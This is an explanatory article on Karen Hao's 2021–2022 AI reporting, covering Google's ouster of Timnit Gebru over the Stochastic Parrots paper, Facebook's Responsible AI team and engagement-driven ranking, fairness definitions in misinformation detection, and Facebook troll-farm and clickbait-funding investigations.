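# Karen Hao's AI reporting at MIT Technology Review, 2021 to 2022

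## What was Karen Hao's job, and how did she follow the Timnit Gebru case?

Karen Hao is an American journalist who covered artificial intelligence from 2018 until spring 2022 for MIT Technology Review, a magazine owned by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In her last year and a half there, she reported on Google's break with the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, investigated Facebook's Responsible AI team, and led a series on what she called AI colonialism. She later extended the series' argument in *Empire of AI* (2025), a book about OpenAI. Her reporting from this period examined what large companies do with AI and how far anyone inside or outside them can hold them to account.

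Before becoming a journalist, Hao earned a degree in mechanical engineering at MIT, with a minor in energy studies, and worked as an application engineer at the first start-up to spin out of Google X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects. She was also a reporter and data scientist at the news site Quartz, according to Talking Biz News, a trade site about business journalism. At MIT Technology Review she wrote The Algorithm, a weekly newsletter on AI, and co-produced the podcast In Machines We Trust. The newsletter earned a Webby nomination in 2019 and the podcast a Front Page Award in 2020, according to *Karen Hao*, a biography on the site of the Rainforest Journalism Fund, which later funded her.

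On 20 April 2021, the podcast network Earwolf still called Hao senior AI reporter in its notes to *Why Facebook Refuses to Fix the Misinformation Crisis It Created* (2021). When the Wall Street Journal hired her in March 2022, Talking Biz News called her senior artificial intelligence editor. Her promotion therefore came between those dates, after the Gebru stories and the Facebook investigation.

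### Models, bias and the people paid to look for it

A machine-learning model is a program that learns patterns from example data and uses them to predict or decide. Engineers feed it examples, such as correctly labeled photographs, and adjust its internal numbers until its answers fit, rather than writing its rules by hand. A large language model is a machine-learning model trained on very large amounts of text. Given some words, it estimates which word is likely to come next, and by repeating that step it can write whole pages. Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-3 were the familiar examples in 2020.

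AI bias is a model's tendency to treat some groups of people worse than others. Gebru had become known for a paper showing that facial recognition was less accurate at identifying women and people of colour. Hao gave another example on the Earwolf podcast: Facebook's advertising system could learn to show houses for sale to white users and houses for rent to Black users. A model can produce such a result without anyone intending it, by picking up a pattern and repeating it.

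By 2020 several technology companies employed researchers to find faults like these in their own products. Emily M. Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington, told Hao that many of the best people in AI ethics worked there because that was where the money was. The arrangement is clearly weak because the company under examination pays the examiner and can decide what gets published. Gebru's exit made this general news. VentureBeat, a technology news site, noted in March 2021 that the annual AI Index listed ethics stories, including Gebru's firing, among the most popular AI news of 2020. That same week a group of Google employees asked Congress and state lawmakers to protect whistleblowers in AI ethics.

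### The paper Google wanted withdrawn

Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team and had co-founded Black in AI, a nonprofit that supports Black researchers in the field. On the evening of 2 December 2020, she announced on Twitter that Google had ended her employment. Hao's first news report included Gebru's statement that she had not resigned, although a senior manager had told her team that she had. Mind Matters quoted the report in *Google’s Leading AI Ethics Researcher Fired, Amid Controversy* (2020).

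The quarrel was over the research paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" Six people had written the draft, four of them at Google. Hao obtained a copy from Bender, the only co-author besides Gebru willing to be named. On 4 December she summarized it in MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), identifying four main risks it described.

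The first concern was that training a model takes a great deal of computing and therefore electricity. Hao reported estimates from a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and collaborators, which the draft had drawn on. Training one language model with neural architecture search, in which a computer tries out many possible designs, was estimated to emit 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent, roughly the lifetime emissions of five average American cars. The estimate for training BERT was 1,438 pounds, nearly as much as a round-trip flight between New York and San Francisco. The first figure is more than 400 times the second and comes from an unusually compute-intensive procedure, so it is a poor guide to the emissions of a typical model at the time. However, Hao treated both figures as minimums because developers train a model many times before they finish. Gebru and her co-authors were equally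 concerned that only wealthy organisations can afford such models, while climate change hits marginalised communities hardest.

The next risk the draft described was in the training data. Developers who need enormous amounts of text take what they can find online, including abuse. The draft also described two less obvious problems. Movements such as MeToo and Black Lives Matter try to change how people speak, but a model trained on a vast amount of internet text will miss the new usage. Countries with less internet access produce less online text, so a model's language skews towards that of the richest countries. When a data set is too large to document, nobody can check it for these distortions or trace a harm back to its source.

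The paper also warned that large language models were drawing effort away from other research. Companies can make money from a model that handles language well whether or not it understands anything, so they keep paying for bigger ones and put less effort into models that might achieve understanding or that work from small, carefully chosen data sets. Hao wrote in 2020 that most AI researchers accepted that large language models do not really understand language, a position that later models have made much harder to defend.

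The last risk the draft described was deception. Fluent text persuades people, so a language model is useful to anyone spreading falsehoods about an election or a pandemic. It can also mislead by accident. The draft cited a Palestinian man whom police arrested after Facebook's translation system turned his "good morning" in Arabic into "attack them" in Hebrew. The incident happened in 2017 and involved a translation tool, so it shows more about misplaced trust in machine output than about the models the paper criticised.

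### Google's account against Gebru's

None of this was especially new. The draft had 128 references, and Bender described its purpose as taking stock of existing research. But Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff in an email he later put online that the paper fell below Google's standard because it ignored too much relevant work, particularly recent work on making models more energy-efficient and on reducing bias. He also wrote that the authors had allowed only a day for internal review, and that Gebru had said she would resign unless Google met certain conditions.

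Hao had the draft, so she could check the first complaint. The draft mentioned several efforts to shrink models and reduce the computing they required, and others to measure bias, but argued that these had not been enough. Dean's criticism was therefore at least too sweeping, though measuring bias is different from reducing it and he may have had other papers in mind. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google AI researcher in Montreal, said publicly that reviewers had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. His experience suggests that this paper got unusual treatment, though one researcher's account cannot establish how Google normally reviewed papers.

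Gebru and Google disagree about whether she resigned, but they agree that she raised the possibility of leaving. She said she had asked to negotiate a last date after her holiday. In *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, a long account for Wired, Simonite (2021) also reported that she had conditionally offered to leave. She had not agreed to leave immediately, and Google cut off her corporate email before she returned. Hao's phrase, that Google "forced out" Gebru, fits those facts without relying on either side's word for them.

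Hao interviewed Gebru by video on 14 December, and MIT Technology Review (2020) published the conversation two days later. By Gebru's account, Megan Kacholia, a vice president at Google Research, told the authors on the Thursday before Thanksgiving to retract the paper. Gebru spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page reply to the criticism she had been able to gather, and sent it on Friday 27 November with a request for further conversation. Kacholia replied on Monday, asking her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or taken the authors' names off it. Two days later Gebru lost her job, and she learned of it from the people who reported to her.

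Gebru told Hao that public relations and policy staff had "watered down" her team's results before, and that she had expected them to do it again. She also said that people she could not identify had used their rank in the review. Before the review, she said, she and her coauthors had sent the draft to many of the researchers they cited, including people who built large language models and people likely to disagree.

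Google declined to comment on the interview, so much of this account comes from Gebru's memory and her own emails. Simonite later reported the order to retract as well. Gebru's view of Dean's motives is weaker evidence. She partly acknowledged this, saying she was still trying to work out what had happened and did not think the outcome was only about the paper.

Asked what should happen next, Gebru called for more independent research, with funders other than corporations and the US defence research agency DARPA. She also wanted outside oversight and legal protection for staff who report problems. She did not call for companies to end their own ethics research, but warned that without these changes their ethics researchers could become a "fig leaf", a term she credited to her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell. By 15 December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition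 against her dismissal.

Google then fired Mitchell in February 2021, alleging that she had broken its code of conduct. According to AIWI, an organisation that documents whistleblower cases in AI, Google announced changes to its diversity policies the same day, after an internal investigation of Gebru's exit, and placed the Ethical AI team in a new centre for responsible AI. Google had now removed both of the team's leaders within three months, giving different reasons for each. Mitchell's dismissal does not by itself prove that Google was punishing research.

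The paper's authors still presented it on 10 March 2021 at a leading conference on fairness and accountability in computing, the University of Washington reported. The published version, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, lists four authors, one under the name "Shmargaret Shmitchell". They recommended that developers weigh environmental and financial costs before they start, document their data sets instead of taking in everything on the web, and look for research directions other than ever larger models.

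### Three articles on the alternatives

In her further coverage of AI ethics in 2021, Hao took up the question of who else could criticise a company if its own ethics team could not be relied on to do so, a practical problem that the Gebru case had raised.

MIT Technology Review's *Worried About Your Firm's AI Ethics?* (15 January 2021) describes one commercial answer, start-ups that help companies audit their AI. It opens with Rumman Chowdhury, who had led responsible AI work at the consulting firm Accenture. Auditing a single model there could take months, partly because a client's data scientists, lawyers and executives could hardly understand one another. In late 2020 she left to found Parity AI, whose software was meant to cut the job to a few weeks. Clients first choose what to audit for, such as bias or legal compliance, and then receive recommendations. Such start-ups had at first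 served mostly finance and health care, which regulators already watched closely. Newer clients worried about acting responsibly or wanted to be ready for regulation. An outside auditor has more distance than an employee, but still depends partly on the client, who chooses what to audit for and pays the bill.

In May, Hao published *The race to understand the exhilarating, dangerous world of language AI*. Google had just announced plans to integrate LaMDA, a conversational language model, into its main search service, although research had already shown that such models absorb harmful ideas from their data. Hao contrasted this with BigScience, a project in which hundreds of scientists were trying to study these models openly. Members of the project wrote in VentureBeat's *NLP needs to be open* that it included more than 500 researchers from 45 countries. They planned to build a multilingual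 data set and a large language model, and to let other scientists examine both.

In 2022 BigScience released BLOOM, a language model that more than 1,000 researchers had helped to make on a public French supercomputer. *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever*, from the French national research organisation CNRS, stresses that the design, the catalogue of data and the training log are all public. This was close to the documentation that Bender and Gebru had asked for. But BLOOM was only partly independent of the large companies. *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model*, from Hugging Face, the AI company that helped organise the project, suggests that people without eight high-end A100 chips use an online service, which ran on Google's hardware.

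BLOOM did not slow the commercial race either. Investors put $1.4 billion into generative AI in 2022, according to figures cited in Tech Brew's *How Google's 2021 AI ethics debate foreshadowed the future* (2023), and two very large deals followed in early 2023. Bender told Tech Brew that she had partly anticipated the companies' plans.

The third article, *Inside the fight to reclaim AI from Big Tech's control* (Hao, 2021), was published on 14 June and dealt with money. It began by reporting that advertising had brought in over $140 billion for Google and $84 billion for Facebook the year before, and that AI helped both companies to aim those advertisements. The same companies had become large funders of university research, and many ambitious scientists had moved to them or held a post in both places. This widened the case beyond Google, because a researcher who leaves a company lab for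 a university may find the same companies paying there. Gebru had made a similar point in December, when she rejected the idea that academia was the clean alternative. Hao responded to this difficulty by describing researchers who were organising outside Big Tech.

### Gebru's own institute

Gebru tried to build the independent research she had called for. In December 2021, a year after leaving Google, she launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). TIME's *Why Timnit Gebru Isn’t Waiting for Big Tech to Fix AI's Problems* (2022) profiled her as it opened. AIWI puts DAIR's funding at more than $3.7 million, which is tiny compared with the budgets Hao had described in June. Alex Hanna, another former member of Google's Ethical AI team, became director of research. Hanna told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that the institute wanted to start from people the technology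 industry usually leaves out.

Rebernik (2023) describes a DAIR fellow, Asmelash Teka Hadgu, who co-founded Lesan, a start-up that provides machine translation for Ethiopian languages. Stochastic Parrots predicted that large models would serve languages like these badly. The record is thinner for later years. PrometheusRoot's *Timnit Gebru*, an online index of her appearances, lists a DAIR livestream from September 2025 and a podcast with Gebru from 2026. These entries show that she was still speaking for the institute in late 2025 and remained active the next year, but not how large or influential DAIR was by then.

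### The move to the Wall Street Journal

Hao left MIT Technology Review in March 2022. The Wall Street Journal hired her to cover technology and society in China, and Talking Biz News reported that she would move to Hong Kong in May. When she left the Journal, the same site reported that she had joined in May 2022. She wrote on Twitter that her first day was 31 March, so the later date probably reflects her move to Hong Kong. The AI colonialism series was published in April, after she had started at the Journal.

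She gave no public reason for leaving. Her post mentioned the new beat, the move and her pleasure at her new colleagues.

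## What did the Facebook investigation find, and on what evidence?

In March 2021, three months after her interview with Gebru, Hao published an investigation of a similar group at Facebook, the Responsible AI team. Hao (2021), in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, reported that the team concentrated on AI bias and had no mandate to deal with the misinformation and hate speech that the company's ranking models helped to spread. In her account, Facebook favored work on bias because it protected the company's growth, while work on misinformation threatened it. The records of a US House of Representatives committee contain the full text as it stood on 25 March 2021.

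### An offer from the press office

The story began in spring 2020, when Ari Entin, who ran communications for Facebook's AI work, emailed Hao to ask whether she wanted a closer look at that work. A year earlier, the company had given the New York Times a series of interviews with its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, and the paper had published a sympathetic profile. Hao talked to several of Facebook's AI leaders and chose to write about Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, the head of the Responsible AI team, and Entin agreed.

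Hao interviewed Quiñonero for many hours by video, with Entin on the call. She also spoke to executives, current and former employees, people elsewhere in the industry and outside experts. Many would talk only anonymously, because they had signed nondisclosure agreements or feared retaliation. Facebook did not give her an interview with Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive.

Hao wrote that whenever she asked about misinformation, Entin and Quiñonero dropped the request or steered her back to bias. The Next Web's *Facebook AI boss Yann LeCun goes off in Twitter rant* quotes a tweet in which she said Facebook had given her an early draft of a research paper and timed its publication to her article. She told Earwolf that it took her eight of her nine months of reporting to understand that her story was about what the team did not do. She named Facebook executives, a former manager and several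 outside experts, but some of the most damaging claims about events inside the company come from unnamed former employees.

### From predicted clicks to a ranked feed

Quiñonero joined Facebook from Microsoft in 2012 to work on advertising. His team's models predicted who would click on which advertisement, and the news feed team soon wanted the same techniques. On a machine-learning podcast, Gradient Dissent's *Joaquin Candela — Definitions of Fairness*, he described how feed ranking worked in those years. For each post a user might see, separate models estimate the probability that the user will click, comment or share. Each action is worth a certain number of points. In the simplest version, the post's score is:

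score = (points per click × probability of a click) + (points per comment × probability of a comment) + (points per share × probability of a share)

Posts with the highest scores appear at the top of the feed. In an invented example, a click earns 1 point, a comment 5 and a share 10. A cousin's holiday photograph with a 10% chance of a click, 1% of a comment and 0.5% of a share scores 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.20. An angry rumour with chances of 8%, 4% and 2% scores 0.08 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.48. The rumour ranks higher although fewer people would click on it, and the score doesn't depend on whether it is true.

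When Quiñonero arrived, a new model could take six to eight weeks to build, train and test. He wanted his engineers to release one every week, which led to FBLearner Flow, a shared platform where people with little AI experience could train models. By May 2016, more than a quarter of the company's engineers used the platform and it had produced over a million models, according to Facebook's *Introducing FBLearner Flow*.

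Engineers ran experiments to choose among these models. In Hao's account, a team first trains a model, either to rank posts or to catch posts that break the rules. It then tests the model on a small group of users and measures likes, comments and shares. If engagement falls too far, the team discards the model. Otherwise it deploys the model and keeps monitoring the figures. Her named source is Krishna Gade, the engineering manager for the news feed from 2016 to 2018, who said his engineers received alerts every few days when likes or comments were down. Hao wrote that the process was still the same in 2021, but Gade had left the job three years earlier.

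She gave no figure for "too far", and on the podcast she described some room for argument. If a model reduced engagement but worked very well against misinformation, several teams could discuss whether the loss was worth it. She said that in most cases they decided it was not, and the engineers had to start again. The same test applied to content-moderation models, so a team that had built a better detector of harmful posts still had to justify the drop in engagement.

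### Why inflammatory posts do well

Zuckerberg himself published a chart in November 2018 showing that engagement rose as a post came closer to breaking Facebook's rules. He attributed this to human behaviour in the accompanying note, which Facebook (2020) later sent to members of a Dutch working group on misinformation. He wrote that people react more to sensational material, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it, and that cable news and tabloids show the same pattern. Hao blamed the models that maximise engagement. She told Earwolf that Zuckerberg's explanation assumed Facebook could not be designed differently.

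Both explanations can be right. People's tastes could produce the rising curve even in a feed sorted by date, and a ranking model that has learned those tastes will then show more people the posts that match them. But the chart doesn't show how much the ranking adds. It also measures how close posts are to banned content, not whether they are false.

Hao's evidence of Facebook's own contribution came partly from the Wall Street Journal. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020) described a 2016 internal presentation by Monica Lee, a Facebook researcher, who found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups. The Journal also reported from the presentation that Facebook's recommendation tools accounted for 64% of all joins to extremist groups, which is the best-known number in Hao's article. That figure covers suggested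 groups, not the news feed, and it comes without a comparison to other kinds of groups. If recommendations accounted for a similar share of joins to gardening groups, the number would show how people find groups on Facebook in general, though the company would still have been directing people to extremist groups.

Hao also relied on the Journal for her account of a task force that Chris Cox, then chief product officer, set up in 2017. The task force found a correlation between maximising engagement and political polarisation, and proposed remedies such as suggesting a wider range of groups. Its members admitted that some of their ideas were "antigrowth", and most did not go ahead. Facebook had disputed the Journal's account the day after it appeared. In *Investments to Fight Polarization*, Rosen (2020), the company's vice president for integrity, objected that the Journal had picked out a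 couple of rejected projects and ignored dozens of changes that the research had informed. Hao's article linked to his reply.

Hao's own evidence on polarisation came from a former AI researcher who had joined Facebook in 2018 and spoke anonymously. He said his team tracked users' opinions and engagement, and found in study after study that models built to maximise engagement made people more extreme. Users who engaged with melancholy posts could also end up seeing increasingly negative material. The team proposed that, for these users, the ranking models should stop maximising engagement alone. A Facebook spokesperson said she could find no documentation of that proposal. Hao published no figures from the studies, so readers cannot judge how large the effect was or how well the team separated it from other causes.

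The same man called another project, to detect suicide risk in live video, mostly a "PR stunt". Facebook answered that the team had since identified users at risk and increased the number of welfare checks. Zuckerberg claimed in his 2018 note that the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in a year. But Facebook did not release data on how many checks involved real emergencies, so outsiders could not test either side's claim about the model's accuracy.

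### Why moderation models ran late

Zuckerberg proposed using more AI to fix this. Facebook would train content-moderation models to recognise borderline posts and then show those posts to fewer people, so that engagement would fall instead of rising as posts came closer to breaking Facebook's rules.

Hao doubted that moderation models could keep pace with new falsehoods. Each model had to learn from thousands, and often millions, of examples. One that had learned to detect Holocaust denial could not immediately recognise denial of the genocide of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar. While Facebook collected examples of a new lie, its ranking models still promoted the lie if people reacted to it, as they would any other post. Once the moderation model had learned to detect the lie, users could change a few words to evade it again.

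Facebook's numbers show real progress, and *Social Engagement vs. Social Good*, a short commentary on Hao's article, noted that she had said little about it. In 2018, Facebook's AI found 52% of the hate speech the company removed before anyone reported it. By the third quarter of 2020, that share was about 95%. But both percentages count only posts that Facebook removed, so they don't measure how much hate speech its models and moderators missed. Hao was too pessimistic about the technology's longer-term prospects. She told Earwolf that AI experts on average expected a nuanced understanding of language to take decades, but language models made much of that progress within a few years.

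### How bias became the team's main job

Schroepfer asked Quiñonero to start a team in 2018, after news broke that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had taken the personal data of tens of millions of Americans from Facebook. The Society and AI Lab (SAIL) began that April with five people and a loose brief to study how the company's algorithms affected society. One of the five, Isabel Kloumann, brought an early tool for measuring bias in models.

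An unnamed former leader in Facebook's AI organisation remembered a proposal to detect comments expressing extreme views and hide them unless a user chose to see them. SAIL's members hoped the team would eventually review AI projects across the company and stop those that broke its guidelines. But former employees told Hao that it was hard to get money or support for work that did not help Facebook grow.

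In late August 2018, before the US midterm elections, President Donald Trump and other Republicans accused the big platforms of suppressing conservatives, and a Trump tweet spread the hashtag #StopTheBias. On 20 September Zuckerberg met Quiñonero for the first time since SAIL was created. He wanted to know what Quiñonero had learned about AI bias and how to remove it from content-moderation models. From then on, Hao reported, the team's top priority was bias, and the team had more money and people.

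Hao inferred that Zuckerberg was responding to the Republicans. She acknowledged on the podcast that Facebook never confirmed he had asked about anti-conservative bias at the meeting, and that the timing had persuaded her. In the article, a spokesperson denied that the company had pursued this work to protect growth or prepare for regulation, and said it had built the team "because it was the right thing to do".

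Facebook's work on bias began before the hashtag, so the Republican campaign cannot explain why it started. The timing suggests that the campaign may explain why the work grew so quickly that autumn. Quartz's *Facebook says it has a tool to detect bias* reported that Kloumann had presented the tool, Fairness Flow, at Facebook's developer conference on 2 May 2018. The company had already used it on a job-recommendation algorithm, to compare results for men and women and for people over and under 40. Hao also reported that Schroepfer expected Congress to legislate against algorithmic discrimination, and that the US housing department took action against Facebook over its housing advertisements a few months after the meeting.

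SAIL merged with a privacy group in 2020 to form the Responsible AI team. Hao found that no team, including this one, had a mandate to change the ranking models to curb misinformation. She checked this after Entin and another spokesperson gave her a full list of Facebook's other projects on misinformation, hate speech and polarisation. The company replied that it had spread the task among those with the right expertise instead of using one specific team. Hao contrasted this with an earlier interview in which Schroepfer called a dedicated team "best practice" for an important and poorly defined problem.

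The list is good evidence that nobody had overall responsibility, but weaker evidence that nobody was changing what the ranking models did, because Zuckerberg had promised in 2018 to reduce the spread of borderline posts in the news feed and in all recommendations. Hao's finding is easiest to defend as the narrower claim that no team had the job of replacing engagement as the goal. Demoting posts that a moderation model has already caught doesn't change that goal.

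A month after the Capitol riot of January 2021, Hao asked Quiñonero why his team had not looked at the ranking models. He said that was other teams' job and that his own could not study everything. When she pressed him on whether algorithms had really done nothing to change the problem of lies and hate speech, he said he did not know.

Hao concluded that the team's work was "essentially irrelevant" to fixing misinformation. VentureBeat's *AI experts warn Facebook's anti-bias tool is completely insufficient* reported that Facebook contested this phrase later that month. The phrase is too sweeping. Quiñonero told Gradient Dissent about the team's work on an Indian general election, when Facebook used models to pick out posts about politics for human reviewers to check. If a model overestimates the number of such posts in one language, reviewers spend too much time on that language and too little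 on others. The team therefore checked that a score of 0.6 meant roughly a 60% chance that a post was about politics, whatever its language. This helped protect speakers of different languages more fairly against election falsehoods, though it did nothing about the ranking that spread them.

### Two meanings of fairness

Fairness Flow lets engineers compare a model's accuracy across groups of users, such as a speech-recognition model's accuracy on different accents. Hao reported that its guidelines offered four definitions of fairness and that nobody enforced them. She also reported that product teams did not have to test their models and that their pay still depended on engagement and growth. Twenty days after her article, Facebook's *How we're using Fairness Flow to help build AI that works better* (2021) confirmed that the tool was "currently optional" and stated an aim of eventually requiring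 fairness assessments.

The definition of fairness mattered most in the argument over how misinformation models should treat conservatives. In a case study for Fairness Flow, the Responsible AI team wrote that a fair model need not affect conservatives and liberals equally. If one side posts more misinformation, the model should flag more of that side's posts. But members of the policy team under Joel Kaplan, Facebook's vice president for global public policy and its highest-ranking Republican, held that such models should not affect conservatives more than liberals. In his 2018 note, Zuckerberg had called these two ideas equality of treatment and equality of impact, and had warned that guaranteeing both is often impossible.

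*Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), whose co-authors include Quiñonero and Kloumann, sets out the reasoning behind the first definition. Suppose leaving up a harmful post is *c* times as bad as removing an acceptable one, and a post has probability *p* of breaking the rules. Removing it has an expected harm of 1 − *p*, and leaving it up has an expected harm of *c* × *p*. The two are equal when *p* = 1/(1 + *c*), so a moderation system should remove every post above that threshold. If *c* is 4, the threshold is 20%. If removing an acceptable post is ten times as bad as leaving up a harmful one, *c* is 0.1 and the threshold is 91%.

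The formula does not include how often a group breaks the rules. If each kind of mistake does the same harm whichever group it affects, both groups should face the same threshold, and the group that breaks the rules more often will have more posts removed.

A hypothetical example shows what happens under the other definition. Groups A and B each post 1,000 items, and 100 of A's and 50 of B's are false. A detector catches 80% of the false items in each group and, for simplicity, never flags a true one. When told to flag the same number of items from each group, the engineers flag less of A's content.

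| | False items | Flags at 80% for both groups | Flags after the demand | Catch rate after the demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 80 | 40 | 40% |
| Group B | 50 | 40 | 40 | 80% |
| Both | 150 | 120 | 80 | 53% |

The number of false items left in A's posts rises from 20 to 60. The engineers could instead raise B's flags to 80, but B has only 50 false items, so at least 30 of those flags would be on true items. The damage grows as the gap between the groups' false-item counts widens. If B had posted only 5 false items, the detector would flag 4 of them, and limiting A to 4 flags as well would cut A's catch rate to 4%.

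Hao reported that a detector of false medical claims had clearly cut the audience for campaigns against vaccines, but that Kaplan's team blocked it because it affected conservatives more. The team told the researchers to remove the difference. Hao's source said the modified model would have had no effect on the actual problem. That would be nearly true if almost all the posts the original caught came from one political side, but Hao gave no numbers.

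The only source for the story is one anonymous former researcher. A spokesperson for Kaplan's team declined to comment on the record about the retraining of misinformation models. Hao wrote that such interventions happened "countless other times", and cited the Washington Post, the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times for cases in which Facebook's policy staff had weakened or stopped measures against divisive or harmful content. The spokesperson denied that there was a pattern and said the papers had mischaracterised individual instances. The other reports make the researcher's account more believable, but they cover different projects, so they do not confirm what happened to the detector.

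Kaplan's team could legitimately have worried that the people labelling posts judged conservatives more harshly, because a model trained on those labels would reproduce the bias. Bakalar and colleagues recognise this danger and propose comparing labellers' decisions with more reliable ones. Unequal flagging is therefore a good reason to check the labels, but requiring equal flagging skips that check and weakens the detector even when the labels are right.

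### The corrections

The article carries two corrections, both on this part of the story. An earlier version suggested that Kaplan had used Fairness Flow, which he had not. According to the corrected text, members of his team used the idea of fairness to request retraining that contradicted the Responsible AI team's guidelines. Hao also acknowledged that many of the incidents happened before Facebook adopted Fairness Flow, so the tool did not cause them. She was concerned that engineers who used it with the policy team's definition of fairness would routinely make the same mistake.

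The other correction clarified that Rachad Alao, the Responsible AI team's engineering director, joined Facebook in April 2019. Right after describing the September 2018 meeting, Hao quoted him as saying that leadership had been "very, very pushy" about expanding the bias work. He could speak about the pressure that followed, but he was not yet at the company when Zuckerberg set the priority.

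## How did Facebook respond, and what has later evidence shown?

Facebook rejected the article within days. Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer who had asked for the team, called its core narrative incorrect. A spokesperson pointed VentureBeat to this as the company's official response, and the site noted that Schroepfer had made no effort to dispute the reported facts. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, did dispute them, telling Hao on Twitter that her piece was "full of factual errors and incorrect assumptions of ill intent", but he named no error in the tweets that The Next Web reproduced. Hao and her editor reviewed the alleged inaccuracies and found none. The article does carry two corrections, but they do not undermine its main argument.

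LeCun had started the exchange by announcing the fairness paper that Facebook had timed to coincide with Hao's article. Hao told readers who took the paper for a hasty reply that Facebook had hoped it and the article would complement each other.

His more substantial objection was about polarisation. He wrote that it was rising only in the United States and had begun before Facebook existed, while many countries where people used Facebook just as much had become less polarised. He blamed cable news and talk radio. *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2022) partly supports his objection. It compares twelve rich countries over four decades and finds the largest rise in the United States, smaller rises in five others and falls in six. So rising polarisation is not unique to the United States, but Facebook is clearly not enough to polarise a country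 by itself. The comparison can't show whether Facebook's ranking models worsen polarisation where other causes are already at work.

Mark Zuckerberg made much the same case to Congress on 25 March 2021, at a House hearing on disinformation. Ohlheiser (2021), a colleague of Hao's, reported in *Mark Zuckerberg still won’t address the root cause of Facebook’s misinformation problem* that Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, cited Hao's article and its anonymous researcher on polarisation. Dingell asked Zuckerberg whether his 2018 statement that borderline posts get more engagement was still accurate. The headline indicates that Ohlheiser thought he avoided the underlying problem. The Washington Times (2021) quoted him as saying that day that the polarising effect of social networks was "not at all clear from the evidence or research". According to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript,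 he also told another member that much misinformation travels through private messages, which no algorithm ranks. That may be true, but it does not answer Dingell's question about engagement with posts.

### The troll-farm study

In September 2021 Hao published a story based on an internal Facebook study from October 2019, *How Communities Are Exploited on Our Platforms*, which a former employee had given her. Jeff Allen, a data scientist, wrote the study and left the company that month, partly because he felt that leadership had ignored his work, according to the person who leaked it. MIT Technology Review put the whole study online, so readers could check her account against it.

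Allen studied troll farms, organised groups that post provocative or false content to build large audiences. He counted about 15,000 Facebook pages with mostly American audiences run by people in Kosovo and Macedonia. He measured the pages' combined reach, counting each person once no matter how many of the posts they saw. The pages reached 140 million US users a month and 360 million people worldwide a week. He also measured the combined reach of the pages aimed at particular groups.

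| Pages counted together | US users reached per month | Share who had never followed any of the pages | Rank among pages for that audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| All troll-farm pages | 140 million | 75% | First on Facebook in the US |
| Christian American | 75 million | 95% | First |
| Women | 60 million | 90% | Fifth |
| Black American | 30 million | 85% | First |
| Native American | 400,000 | 90% | Second |

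Walmart's page came second, with a reach of 100 million. The comparison exaggerates the troll farms' prominence because it sets the combined reach of thousands of pages against that of one. Reach also doesn't measure how much each person saw or whether it was false. Someone who scrolled past one stolen Bible verse counts the same as someone who read political lies every day. But Allen also ranked pages individually, which largely avoids the problem of combining their reach. Troll farms ran all 15 of the top pages for Christian Americans, 10 of the top 15 for Black Americans and 4 of the top 12 for Native Americans.

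Some summaries of the study got details wrong. Salon's *Facebook allowed trolls to reach 140 million Americans a month* (2021) attributed the figure of 30 million Black Americans to a single page, and Sydney Business Insights dated the study to the run-up to the 2016 election. MinistryWatch's *Fake Facebook Pages Lure Millions of Careless Christians* said troll farms ran 19 of the top 20 Christian pages, all except that of the magazine Guideposts. This agrees with Allen's other figure if Guideposts ranked below fifteenth. Hao also made an error in November, when she wrote that the farms had reached "nearly half a million Americans", apparently meaning nearly half of all Americans.

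The 75% figure is the relevant one for Hao's March article. Roughly 105 million of the people reached had never asked to see these pages. Allen attributed this to Facebook not penalising copied posts, which let a troll farm repost already viral content on dozens of pages. When a user commented on or shared such a post, Facebook showed it to that user's friends, and the ranking models then favoured it because it was getting engagement. Friends therefore helped spread the posts, but Facebook had decided how widely a comment should distribute a post.

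He suggested ranking pages with a "graph-based authority measure" of the kind Google uses in search. A page gains authority when other authoritative pages link to it. A farm that can copy a popular post in seconds still can't easily get respected publishers to link to it.

Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesperson, said the company "had already been investigating these topics" when Allen wrote his report, and had since set up teams, made new policies and taken aggressive action against such networks. Hao found five of the pages still active just before publication. David Agranovich, Facebook's director of global threat disruption, objected that the operators were financially motivated spammers and that confusing them with influence operations helped nobody. Their motive matters less to people who see the posts, but he had a point about the word "troll". Allen himself thought most of the operators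 wanted money, and Hao acknowledged in her September article that nobody had found concrete evidence tying them to Russia's Internet Research Agency, which had targeted the same groups in 2016.

### Paying the clickbait farms

Hao (2021) reported in *How Facebook and Google fund global misinformation* that much of the spammers' money came from the platforms. Facebook's Instant Articles programme opened publishers' articles inside the Facebook app instead of on the publishers' websites. Facebook could then place advertisements in the articles, keep 30% of the revenue and pay the publishers the rest. Big Western publishers lost interest because they could earn more elsewhere, but in Myanmar a successful clickbait operator could make thousands of dollars a month, ten times the average salary.

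Hao worked on the data with Allen, who by then led a nonprofit, the Integrity Institute. They took page data from CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool for tracking public posts, and Facebook's own lists of publishers registered for payments. Allen wrote an algorithm to find groups of pages that posted the same material in close coordination, in languages not widely used in the country the pages were run from. They kept only the groups in which at least one page was registered for payments or heavily promoted a registered page. They found more than 2,000 pages run from Cambodia and Vietnam, many aimed at Myanmar, and over 400 foreign-run pages aimed at Americans.

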